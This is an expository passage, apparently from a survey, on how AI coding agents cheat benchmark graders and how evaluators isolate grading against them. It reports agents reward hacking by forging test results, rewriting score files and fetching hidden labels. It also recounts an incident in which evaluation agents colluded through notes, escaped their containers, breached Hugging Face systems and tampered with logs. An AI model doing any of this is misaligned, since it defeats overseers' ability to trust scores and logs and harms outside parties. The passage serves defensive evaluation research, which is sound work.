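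Checking agents' runs for cheating was a weaker defence than hiding the tests. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models review records of runs that had cheated successfully. On the SWE-bench tasks, the models caught 42% to 65% of the cheating. They missed some cases because the agent had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the software compatible with older versions.

### Letting the agent stop

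An agent with no write access can still face a test that no honest solution passes. In the main ImpossibleBench experiments, agents received feedback and another attempt after a failed submission, even though the prompt told them to stop if a test was faulty. Across all models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

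Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human help, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved.

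In the permission table, this option is permission to message the maintainer but not to change anything. The maintainer can handle the message as an ordinary error report. An evaluator still has to decide how to score a run that ends this way. If stopping always counts as a failure, an agent in training has no reason to prefer it to any other failure, but if stopping always earns credit, the agent can earn it by objecting to every hard task. A sensible rule is to leave the task unscored until someone has checked the objection, then remove the task for every agent if the test is wrong and record a failure if it isn't.

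## Weaknesses when evaluator and system share infrastructure

The ABS agent's broken interpreter may still pass even if the agent can't read or change any of the judging tests. The grader has to run the interpreter, read its output and send a verdict to the score records. If the agent's code controls any program or file used in these steps, the grader may compare a made-up output with the correct answer, or collect a verdict that the comparison never produced.

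### What the two sides may share

An evaluator and the system it judges are most closely linked when they share a process, which is a running program with its own memory. Many test programs, including the original ABS test, load the candidate's code into their own process, where it can change almost anything else. The results that the process reports are then unreliable, but the grader still relies on them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in SWE-bench. The grader restores the original test files, but the candidate can include other files that the test program loads automatically, and these can turn a reported failure into a pass. CAISI's finding that no edit to the test files worked there is therefore limited reassurance, because this attack doesn't depend on editing them.

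A shared process can also leak answers. According to Houlamy and colleagues, METR saw a model search the running program for the answer that the scoring code had already computed. A grader avoids both problems if it runs the candidate in a separate process, accepts only plain data from it, such as the text "ace", and makes the comparison itself.

However, a grader that reads answers carelessly can still run the candidate's code. AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, ran some answers as code when grading them. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchShield* that some graders load the agent's work from a file format that can carry code. In both cases, the grader relies on the answer being only data. Graders can avoid this by accepting answers only in a size-limited format that can hold nothing but text and numbers.

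Programs in separate processes may still share a file system. In FrontierSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the grader writes the score to a file and another program collects it. The agent could write to the same folder before the grader started, so a score found there might have come from the agent. The collecting program should read scores only from a place that the agent's code can't write to. In another benchmark, the program being tested planned the movements of a two-legged robot. During grading, it could rewrite the file that described the robot and make the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass the physics check. The grader should have used its own copy of that file.

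A grader that works in the agent's container inherits everything the agent left there, including replaced tools, altered libraries and programs still running in the background. It runs as if the container still matched the environment in the frozen set. Houlamy and colleagues compared several common frameworks and found that they allow this. Inspect AI, the framework behind Inspect Evals, keeps its scoring code outside the container, but a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically does so in the agent's container. METR's Task Standard puts the agent and the grader in one container under separate user accounts. SWE-bench uses a fresh container but reads the verdict from a log that the candidate's code can write to. A fresh container therefore solves the problem only if the grader also limits what enters the container and which of its outputs count toward the verdict.

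All the containers on a machine use the same kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in it may reach answers in a neighbouring container. Installing security updates promptly reduces this risk, as does using virtual machines, which each have their own kernel. Keeping the answers on separate hardware reduces it further.

The software that manages the containers can also be a weak point. In one run on SkillsBench, a benchmark with many kinds of task, the management service accepted commands from inside the container without a password. The agent used it to put an answer into a folder its account couldn't write to. The grader rejected the answer for another reason, so the score stayed at zero. Zheng and colleagues point out that this service doesn't appear in any of the task's files, so the task's writers could not have found the fault by checking their own work. Whoever runs the containers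 has to put the service out of the agent's reach.

Tests that run one after another can also share an environment. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The tests ran the Python version first and then the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python version could replace the compiled program with one that printed the right answer. The grader did not check that the program it ran was the one the compiler had made. Build caches, which keep compiled files to save time, create the same risk when a grader reuses one that the agent could write to. Building the submitted source files in a fresh environment for every test removes this risk.

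Agents in runs on different machines can communicate through shared network services. Agents often need to install software packages, so evaluators give them access to a package server and assume they will only download from it. If the server stores what its users send, agents can also use it to pass notes to each other. Model providers also offer file storage and web search, which create similar channels. Evaluators can give each run its own read-only package server and forward only requests for model output to the provider.

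Shared credentials make misuse harder to detect. If a hundred runs use one key, the server can't keep their files separate, and its logs don't show which run did what. The evaluator wrongly assumes the key identifies one well-behaved client. Each run should have its own download-only key.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published BenchJack, a system that looks for these weaknesses before an agent finds them. It directs a coding agent to first map how a benchmark computes its scores and where work from the system under test enters the calculation. The coding agent then searches for known kinds of flaw, and finally builds an attack that aims for the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The attack must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary evaluation.

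Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks with 8,614 tasks in total, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It produced a working attack on every benchmark, and on nine of them the attack earned a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On AgentBench the score stayed below 90% because the attack worked on only one of the benchmark's several kinds of task.

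The audit found 219 distinct flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes.

| Flaw class | What the grader wrongly relies on |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | An environment, or even a process, that the agent could change |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent's not finding answers that are within its reach |
| Remote code execution | Data from the agent that the grader runs as code |
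| Prompt injection of a judge model | The judge's reading the agent's text only as work to be marked, never as instructions |
| Weak string matching | A keyword or fragment as proof of a correct answer |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | A check that wrong work can satisfy, or that never runs |
| Trusting untrusted output | A log, test report or score file that the agent's code could write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent's not using rights that the task never required |

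The number of flaws in a class poorly predicts the damage they can do. Isolation failures were fairly rare, but one could make every task in a benchmark exploitable, whereas many gaps in the evaluation logic affected a single task. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw behind the attack was an isolation failure, reliance on untrusted output, or both.

These results show how high a determined attacker can score, but they don't show that any published model got its score this way. A high score on one of the nine benchmarks may be legitimate, and a reader would need evidence from the run itself to tell.

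Wang and colleagues also wrote a checklist of 30 items for benchmark designers. Its section on isolation has six:

1. Run the evaluation code outside the agent's container or virtual machine.
2. Keep reference answers and marking criteria out of the agent's file system.
3. Make the grader's programs, tests and scoring scripts read-only.
4. Copy the agent's work out of its environment before inspecting it.
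5. Check that the scoring scripts are intact before running them.
6. If the two sides must share an environment, separate them with operating-system permissions.

The evaluator can also test the scoring with almost no effort by running an agent that returns an empty answer to every task. If the agent earns any points, the scoring has a fault.

### What patching repaired

To test whether the benchmarks could be fixed, Wang and colleagues gave each attack to a second coding agent and had it patch the benchmark. Almost all the original attacks then failed. But BenchJack found new attacks when it audited the patched versions, and only four of the patches had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

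When the candidate's code runs in the same process as the test program, a patch usually blocks one file or function and leaves many others that the code can change. Fixing the fault requires moving the grading out of that process. Wang and colleagues therefore treat such faults as design choices that designers have to undo.

Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and patch three times on the four benchmarks where patching had worked best. The share of vulnerable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and on desktop computers. On these two, the attacker found nothing in its last attempt, which is not enough to call them "unhackable", as Wang and colleagues do. The attacker and the defender both used Claude Code, so they may have missed the same weaknesses.

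### The seven dimensions of BenchShield

BenchJack examines a benchmark, but one agent may honestly complete a task that another would cheat on, so BenchShield, from September 2026, also examines individual runs. It records what passes between the agent, the grader and the score records, and checks whether anything crossed a boundary it shouldn't have. Zheng and colleagues define seven conditions for a trustworthy score, which they call integrity dimensions.

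| Dimension | What it requires | A violation in the ABS task |
|---|---|---|
| Observation integrity | Protected material stays hidden from the agent | The agent reads "ace" in the stored answers |
| Authority integrity | The agent controls nothing that decides the outcome | The agent changes the comparison code |
| Handoff integrity | Only declared work passes from the agent to the grader | A changed test setting arrives along with the interpreter's source files |
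| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader | The score records take in a pass that the interpreter's code wrote |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or garbled output never counts as a pass | The interpreter crashes the test program, and the grader records a pass |
| Release and reset integrity | Logs, feedback and leftover files carry nothing improper into a later run | The log of one run shows "ace" to the agent in the next |
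| Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means that the agent did the intended task | An interpreter that treats every step as two passes, because no test uses another number |

Software can check the first six from records of files, permissions and events. The last needs judgement, so BenchShield sends selected evidence to language models that act as auditors. The auditors can flag a run but can't alter the records.

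### Six isolation mechanisms compared

Zheng and colleagues then took 419 known episodes of cheating or attempted cheating, from 178 sets of task files, and worked out which routes each of six common protections would have made impossible on its own. The percentages below are shares of the affected sets of task files.

| Protection, used alone | What it would have removed |
|---|---|
| Running the grader in a separate environment | 82% to 95% of the exposure on each of the first four dimensions |
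| Hiding the grader's files until grading begins | Most of what the separate environment achieves on observation integrity |
| Making the task files read-only | About a third of the exposure on authority integrity |
| Running the agent under an unprivileged account | Roughly half of the exposure on observation and authority integrity |
| Restricting what programs can ask of the kernel | 2% |
| Blocking the network | 2% |

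A separate environment was also the only protection that helped with handoff integrity, reward provenance, or release and reset integrity. None of the six protections affected failure handling or semantic adequacy, because those depend on how the grader interprets a result, and keeping the agent away from the grader doesn't change that.

Two runs on Terminal-Bench 3 earned full marks despite a separate grading environment. One task asked for a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The candidate's source files turned off part of the checking, and the grader built the proof with that setting in place. To close the gap, the grader has to apply its own checking rules regardless of what the candidate contains.

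The other task was to work out which of many untidy billing records belonged to the same customer. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. Its answer was correct, so comparing it with the ground truth could not reveal the cheating, and another agent that did the task honestly got the same score. The grading was based on the assumption that a correct answer had come from the billing records, and the remedy is to keep the labels unpublished.

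The percentages come from analyzing routes that agents had already used. Nobody ran the agents again with the protections in place, and an agent that finds one route closed may look for another. The 2% for blocking the network also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Nearly all the cheating that Kouremetis and colleagues found involved a web search, which blocking the network would have stopped.

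Zheng and colleagues labelled 456 runs by hand and found cheating, including failed attempts, in 314 of them (69%). They had selected these runs from public collections for study, and some of the cheating was deliberately elicited. Public checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 supplied 383 of the runs. The other 73 came from the collections of ClawsBench, a benchmark of office work, and SkillsBench, which together hold 31,482 runs. Nobody labelled the rest, so the 69% can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

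### Infrastructure records and transcripts

A transcript shows what an agent tried to do, but often not whether the attempt affected the score. In the Lean run, for example, the transcript shows that the agent also tried to alter a build cache and gave up. The attempt had no effect on the result, but to know this, a reviewer needs records from outside the agent's environment that show which files the grader received and where the score came from.

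Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 60 tasks. For each task, they planned a safe honest run, an honest run in which cheating was possible, and a run that repeated a known cheat. Of the 180 planned runs, 144 could take place. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 and was right about 121, which gives the reported accuracy of 96%. It abstained on the other 18, and counting those as errors lowers the accuracy to 84%. It wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating and failed to attribute two cheats to the agent, but it certified no cheating run as clean.

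For comparison, a language model judged whether each of 40 runs involved cheating, given the task, the transcript and the result. Its accuracy, averaged over three trials, was 36%, which is worse than the roughly half that guessing would get right. But the 40 runs were a separate sample, and BenchShield also had a reading of the task's files, so the difference between 96% and 36% doesn't measure how much the infrastructure records alone contribute. The 36% also doesn't apply to every review of an agent's work, since model judges did well on EvilGenie's short programs.

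BenchShield takes less than two minutes to check a run's records for violations of the first six conditions, and it needs no language model to do so. The full check, which includes the auditors, costs $5 to $10 per run.

### When the grader fails

A rule in the grading code can prevent a grader from counting a crash as a pass, but no isolation mechanism can. This mistake let GenProg's broken programs score perfectly once their target file was gone, and it still occurs in current benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, recorded no score when its scoring code crashed, and that later steps didn't treat the missing score as a failure. Houlamy and colleagues saw the native grader in one DeepSWE task pass five attempts whose tests had crashed.

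Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks and crashes the grader on 40 of the others. If the grader counts crashes as passes, the agent scores 70%. If it leaves them out of the average, the agent scores 30 out of 60, or 50%. The agent gets the 30% it earned only if crashes count as failures. BenchJack's checklist warns against silently dropping crashed tasks.

Houlamy and colleagues count a crash, timeout or garbled result as a failed attempt if it comes from inside the environment in which the candidate runs, because the candidate controls everything there and an evaluator can't tell an accident from a trick. If the container software itself breaks down, the attempt is void and the evaluator can run it again.

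This rule will sometimes penalize honest work, for instance when an unreliable test hangs, but repeated runs reduce the harm. It is harder to handle output from the candidate that crashes a program on the trusted side. In one early grader, a number reported by the candidate determined how much memory the grader reserved, so a huge number could have used up the machine's memory. Strict limits on size and memory prevent this, and a result that exceeds them should count as a failure. Otherwise, an agent that was about to fail could void the attempt and get another try. Publishing the number of void attempts for each system would make this tactic easier to notice.

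### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Each agent had its own container without direct internet access, but the containers could reach a shared package server. Until early July, many runs used the same credential to access it.

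OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that agents began leaving each other notes on this server in May. The shared credential let them write files, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this. By late June, agents had taken over the server. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the notes, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could send to the server.

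The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way to leave notes. On 9 July, two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their container. When one tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and the agent got out through the package server instead. Over the next four days, agents used passwords and keys left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers (which process datasets), obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

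Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a later six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was instead to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack.

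Greenblatt adds that the agents had a general way of cheating on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. If this account is right, protecting the answers better would not have removed their reason to break in. They would have had less to gain from breaking in if the grader stayed reliable even when agents knew its code. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked for the analysis and restricted it to 7 to 13 July, so the investigators saw only part of the events. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, which is another reason to keep records that agents can't write to.

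OpenAI had assumed that separate containers would isolate the runs and that the package server would supply only packages. Both assumptions also matter for the scores, because an agent that finds a working method in another agent's notes may pass a task it couldn't have solved alone. Its score then reflects the group's work.

### Why a stronger sandbox is not enough

A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running untrusted code. It combines an isolation mechanism, such as a container or a virtual machine, with an access policy. The mechanism enforces a boundary, and the policy determines what may cross it, including which folders the agent can write to, which servers it can reach and which results the grader will accept.

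Most of the attacks in this section used access that the benchmark had granted. In FrontierSWE, the agent could write to the folder from which another program collected the score. Moving everything from a container to a virtual machine would create a stronger boundary, but if that folder stayed in place, the agent could still write to it without breaking the boundary. Houlamy and colleagues make this argument about SWE-bench and the two-language Terminal-Bench task as well. BenchShield's figures support it, since restricting access to the kernel would have removed 2% of the exposure, while a separate grading environment would have removed most of it.

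A good policy can't replace a strong mechanism. OpenAI's policy gave the agents no direct route to the internet, but they exploited software flaws to get one. Evaluators need a policy that grants only what the task requires and a mechanism that holds when an agent attacks it.

Policies are often too coarse to grant only what a task requires. A network filter that allows connections to a package server can't distinguish a download from a message to another agent, because both go to the same address. A filter that inspects each request can tell them apart, but it has to decrypt the traffic, which makes it one more program the evaluator must trust. For many tasks it is simpler to install the packages in the environment image and allow no connections. Where a task needs the live web, the evaluator can at least record the agent's requests somewhere the agent can't edit them.

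## Running the tests and judging the results in separate places

Even in a tightly restricted sandbox, the grader usually has to run the candidate code, and that code can report false results as it runs. Programming contest organisers faced this problem long before AI agents existed.

### What programming contests learned

At the International Olympiad in Informatics, contestants write programs that a grader compiles, runs on test inputs under time and memory limits, and scores by their output. Some contestants try to cheat the grader, and *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) collects attacks that had previously circulated mostly by word of mouth among contest organisers.

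Many of them became possible in 2010, when the Olympiad stopped asking for programs that read and write files. Contestants now write functions that the organisers combine with part of the grader into one program. Mareš illustrates the danger with a guessing game. The grader picks a whole number from 0 to 1,000,000, and the contestant's code has to find it with at most 20 questions of the form "Is it less than *x*?". Twenty are just enough, because each answer halves the possibilities and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The grader counts the questions, but the contestant's code shares the grader's memory, so it can access both the count and the secret number.

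Organisers tried to hide the grader's variables by giving them obscure names, and had the grader start every report with a secret string so that a fake report would stand out. Some contestants cheated successfully anyway. Mareš considers such patches futile and recommends checking the output outside the sandbox after the contestant's program has stopped. In a game like this one, which needs an exchange of messages, the grader can run as a separate process and keep its count there.

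He similarly warns that a submission can make the compiler copy any file it can read into the finished program, so the expected outputs have to be out of reach during compilation as well.

A contest submission is a single program with a known way to start it and a known place for its output, but a coding agent leaves behind a whole environment that it was free to change. In the ABS task, that environment may contain rewritten tests, half-finished builds and replaced utilities alongside the edited interpreter. The grader has to separate the interpreter from these other files before it can run anything.

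### From changed files to a verdict

SplitBench, the grading framework of Houlamy and colleagues, starts by making that separation and then follows the contest rule. A small program on the trusted side holds the expected answers and decides the verdict. Its designers call it the Oracle, but "trusted judge" is a clearer name, since a test oracle is a rule and this is a program that applies one. In the ABS task, it works as follows:

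1. The agent finishes and its environment shuts down. SplitBench compares the interpreter's repository with the original and keeps only the files that changed, leaving out test files and the build cache.
2. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a clean copy of the task's starting environment and builds the interpreter there. No test inputs are present yet.
3. For each group of tests, SplitBench starts a fresh environment from that build and sends in the inputs, such as "abcdef"[::2], without the expected values.
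4. A program called an adapter runs the interpreter on each input and returns whatever comes out. A working interpreter gives "ace". The adapter contains no answers and makes no judgement.
5. SplitBench checks that the reply is plain data of the declared form and size.
6. The trusted judge compares every returned value with the stored one.
7. SplitBench destroys the environment and everything in it.

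The task's 109 inputs run in four groups, and the candidate passes only if every value in every group is right.

The replaced utility that got past Terminal-Bench's checks would be lost in the first step, because it lies outside the repository. Building the interpreter before any inputs arrive follows Mareš's warning about compilers. By the time the inputs arrive, the agent has stopped and the environment has no network connection, so the candidate can't pass them to anyone. SplitBench itself also records which group each reply came from, so a candidate can't present its answers to an easy group as answers to a hard one.

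Some tasks can be judged without running the agent's code. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The trusted judge reads the file, up to a size limit, and compares the moves with its own list.

### Why a forged pass has no effect

Suppose the interpreter doesn't work, but its code takes control of the adapter. Under the native grader that ships with DeepSWE, that code could report that the tests had passed. The trusted judge checks returned values instead, so it would mark "passed" as a wrong answer to "abcdef"[::2].

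To get a pass, the code would have to return "ace" for an expression that it is seeing for the first time, and the right value for each of the other 108 inputs. Even if it could guess each value with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, its chance of getting them all would be

0.9¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. Implementing the slice step is a more reliable way to produce those values.

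Separation protects much less when the right answers are easy to predict. If a test only checks whether an input causes an error, a candidate may be able to work out the answer from the instructions. Separation also doesn't help against an agent that already knows the answers, which is possible here because DeepSWE's tests are public.

When a test uses random inputs, the trusted judge generates them from a secret seed that the evaluator chooses for each run, so even an agent that knows all the grading code can't predict them.

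### Converting 180 existing tasks

Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to try to move every task of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to SplitBench without changing what the tests check. One agent rewrote a task's grading, a reviewer agent looked for ways to cheat it, and they repeated this until the reviewer approved. The median task took just under two hours and cost about $10. The reviewer objected at least once to 173 of the 180 successful conversions and found a security problem in 67 of them, so single, unreviewed attempts would have produced many unsafe graders.

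The conversions covered 112 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks and 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89. Before admitting a conversion, the researchers ran prepared attacks against both the native grader and SplitBench's. The native graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks, more than half, and SplitBench accepted none. Conversions were admitted only if they rejected every attack, so SplitBench's result provides little evidence about attacks that the converting agents hadn't thought of. The native graders' result wasn't subject to this condition.

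To check whether the secure grader also rejected good work, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then graded each attempt with both the native grader and SplitBench. The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the tests to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile. The native grader ran those tests, while SplitBench used the originals. Five more disagreements came from the DeepSWE task mentioned earlier, whose native grader counted crashed tests as passes. In the last one, the agent's solution behaved differently from one run to the next.

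The 98.7% excludes 26 attempts that at least one grader didn't grade. In seven of these, SplitBench rejected the agent's files because of a mistake in two conversions. Counting those seven as disagreements lowers the figure only to 98.2%. The agents passed similar numbers of tasks under both systems, except that GPT passed 134 under SplitBench in one run and 142 natively. SplitBench gives agents less network access and discards software they install outside the task's files, so an honest agent can fail a task that it would pass natively.

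Agreement with the native grader shows that a conversion is faithful, but the verdicts could still be wrong because both graders apply the same tests, which may be flawed.

### Attackers who had read the grading code

Next, Houlamy and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. It tried each task twice, once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with access to the task's grading code as well. It could not read the hidden answers in either attempt. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 243 of the 307 completed attempts and passed the other 64.

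| Cause of the false pass | Attacker knew the design | Attacker had also read the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| A faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| A mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| A flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| All causes | 22 of 139 attempts | 42 of 168 attempts |

Both conversion mistakes were simple. One conversion never checked the server that the agent was supposed to set up. The other had an expected answer in a comment in the trusted judge's code, where the attacker read it. The reviewing agent approved both conversions, although Houlamy and colleagues say a careful human reader would have noticed the mistakes. They recommend having such a reader check a converted benchmark, or running an attack campaign like this one on it, before anyone uses it.

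The three faked implementations show the limit of judging code by its output values. In one task, the agent had to add rolling statistics, such as a moving average, to a software library. Its candidate passed the tests' requests to a different library that already had these functions. The trusted judge received correct numbers but no information about where they came from. In the other two tasks, the candidate's code took over the adapter and supplied outcomes that the attacker could predict from the task and the grading code. Stricter tests could rule out some of these tricks, but catching others would require a review of the candidate's code, which SplitBench stores for that purpose.

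The same attacker also tried the native graders, but the safeguards stopped 264 of 360 attempts, far too many for a fair comparison. Of the 96 attempts it completed, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. The other 16 passed both graders through weak tests or public answers.

### How far the results reach

Finding no flaw in 307 attempts is good evidence, but its scope is narrow. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 1% could still produce no successes. All the attempts also came from one model, which was told not to escape its container, attack the programs that control network access, or gain extra privileges. Houlamy and colleagues added these limits because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. They reviewed the network programs' code and the container settings separately, but no attacker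 tested them.

The paper is a preprint, and its authors plan to release the code and the record of every attempt when it is published. Until then, other researchers can't repeat the tests.

SplitBench also makes an exception to its own rule for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken existing features. Most DeepSWE tasks come with these tests, sometimes thousands of them. Rewriting them all would have been a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept the results that the benchmark's own test program reports. A candidate can forge those results. It still has to return correct values for the new feature, but it could hide that it broke an existing one.

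Fourteen tasks, all from Terminal-Bench, don't fit the design. Some require a running service, which disappears when the agent's environment shuts down. Others need special privileges, put their results outside any folder that SplitBench could capture, or set a speed target. Speed targets are a problem because the candidate controls the environment it runs in, including any clock. Another eight tasks were excluded for other reasons, such as their size or a reference solution that failed the task's tests.

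### Harbor and MirrorCode

Harbor (2026), the software framework whose task format Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE use, announced in May that it could run a task's tests in a separate sandbox. The task's author lists the files that the tests need, and Harbor copies only those, so running programs and replaced utilities stay in the original sandbox. Harbor's *environment variables* page now lists this arrangement as the default.

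For a task like the chess puzzle, where the agent submits a file of moves, running the tests in a new sandbox is nearly as good as using a trusted judge, because the tests never run anything the agent wrote. But the ABS tests have to run the agent's interpreter. This puts the agent's code in the new sandbox with the answers, so the attack that SplitBench blocks would still work.

In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, Harbor's developers proposed a "Worker" as part of Harbor's *Reward Kit*, a package for writing and running graders. The Worker runs the candidate's code under an account with few privileges, so that file permissions prevent it from accessing the answers in the same container. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker.

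Houlamy and colleagues identify three weaknesses that remain with the Worker. A single kernel flaw could expose the answers to the candidate, the test cases still share a container, and each task's author has to decide whether to use the Worker and which of its results to trust. For example, a grader that accepts the candidate's own signal that it finished successfully is no safer than before. These criticisms come from the designers of a competing system, but the first two follow directly from keeping everything in one container. The Worker also has the practical advantage that an author can add it to an existing grader without rewriting the tests to return values.

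MirrorCode comes closer to SplitBench. Its agents rebuild a program after observing only how it behaves, and the benchmark compares the two programs' outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code. This separation is easier to build in MirrorCode because every task has the same form, whereas SplitBench had to fit tests that other people had written for many kinds of work.

| Design | Where the candidate's code runs | Where the comparison with the ground truth happens |
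|---|---|---|
| Harbor, shared container | The agent's container | The same container |
| Harbor, separate sandbox | A new container | The same new container |
| Harbor's Worker | The grader's container, under a restricted account | The same container, under another account |
| MirrorCode | Its own containers | Outside them |
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each group of tests | Outside it, in the trusted judge |

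### Repairing graders by attacking them

Moving the grader is a one-time change. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked how much more protection automatic repairs could add, and whether a cheap model could protect a grader against stronger models.

They began with an audit in which three models tried to pass 1,860 tasks from five collections without solving them or seeing the graders' code. The models passed 409 tasks (22%) this way, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Many tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one would often have left others to exploit.

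The repair method therefore works in rounds. It first moves the grader to a separate sandbox, much as Harbor does. It chooses which files to copy there by running a reference solution and seeing what changes. Then one copy of a model, the attacker, can read the grader's code and looks for a way to pass without doing the task. If it finds one, another copy changes the tests or the list of files. The loop stops when the attacker can't find another way to pass or after 15 rounds.

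A repair can easily make a grader too strict, so each repair must pass three checks. A reviewer looks for changes to what the task requires, the grader must accept a stored set of honest solutions, and a model that hasn't seen the grader must solve the task afresh. In a task about a command-line image classifier, the repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions. The third check then revealed a mistake, because the new solution was equally honest but needed a file that was no longer on the list. The method rejected the repair and produced a better one.

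GPT-5.6 Luna made the repairs for Terminal-Bench. The table shows how well they resisted attacks by the stronger Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, as a share of attempts. Another model checked that each successful attack really was a cheat.

| Grader | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without extra help | Attacks with a list of known tricks | Attacks by a model that could read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
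| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate sandbox and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The separate sandbox defeated most of the known tricks, which depended on replacing tools that the grader would use. It made almost no difference to an attacker that could read the grader, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better against the separate sandbox than against the original grader. After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded in 49.3% of attempts when it could read the grader, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 40.2%. With three tries at each task, Opus 5 got past the grader at least once on 71.6% of tasks.

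So these graders still depend partly on secrecy, which is poor protection when many benchmarks publish their graders. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the verdict still comes from the place where the agent's code runs, a remaining weakness that a different design could remove.

This 63.1% is not directly comparable to the 25% of informed attacks that got past SplitBench, because more than half of SplitBench's tasks come from DeepSWE, whose tests were much harder to pass with incorrect work. SplitBench's attackers could also read the grading code but not the answers, while Zeng and colleagues showed theirs the test files, which may contain answers. No one has yet run both designs on the same tasks with the same attacker.

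The rounds themselves helped. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks in advance instead of running rounds, and made one repair with the same checks, informed attacks by Opus 5 still succeeded 83.3% of the time. Leaving out the checks but keeping the rounds lowered the attack success rate to 57.5%, slightly below the full method's, but the pass rate for honest work fell to 71.2%, and a grader can always block more cheating by rejecting more work. The full method is cheap enough to try, at about $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, not counting some of the judging and review calls.

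The method also handles speed targets, which SplitBench leaves out. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. One grader checked a program's results and then timed it without checking them again, so the attacker wrote a program that computed correct results only during the check. The repaired grader checked every timed result, but it used the same input each time, so a program could compute the answer once and reuse it. The next repair gave every timed run a new input, and three further attacks on that task failed. But across the 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of its informed attacks, so timing untrusted code remains hard.

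### What weak tests still let through

Of the 64 false passes under SplitBench, 47, spread over 34 tasks, came from weak tests. In these cases, the trusted judge compared the right values and reported the result accurately, but the tests checked too little. Zheng and colleagues found that isolation can't fix weak tests.

One of the 34 tasks asks for a sampler, a program that draws random numbers from whatever probability distribution the user specifies. The tests check the numbers from a single run, in which the user asks for the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on zero. They also check that invalid input causes an error and search the code and output for certain text. The attacker's sampler returned normally distributed numbers whatever the user specified, so it was wrong for every distribution except the one in the test.

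The evaluator would expose the attack by also testing an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. About half of the attacker's numbers would be below zero, while an honest sampler would pass without any change. The evaluator could also choose the distributions using a secret seed, so that an agent couldn't prepare for particular ones.

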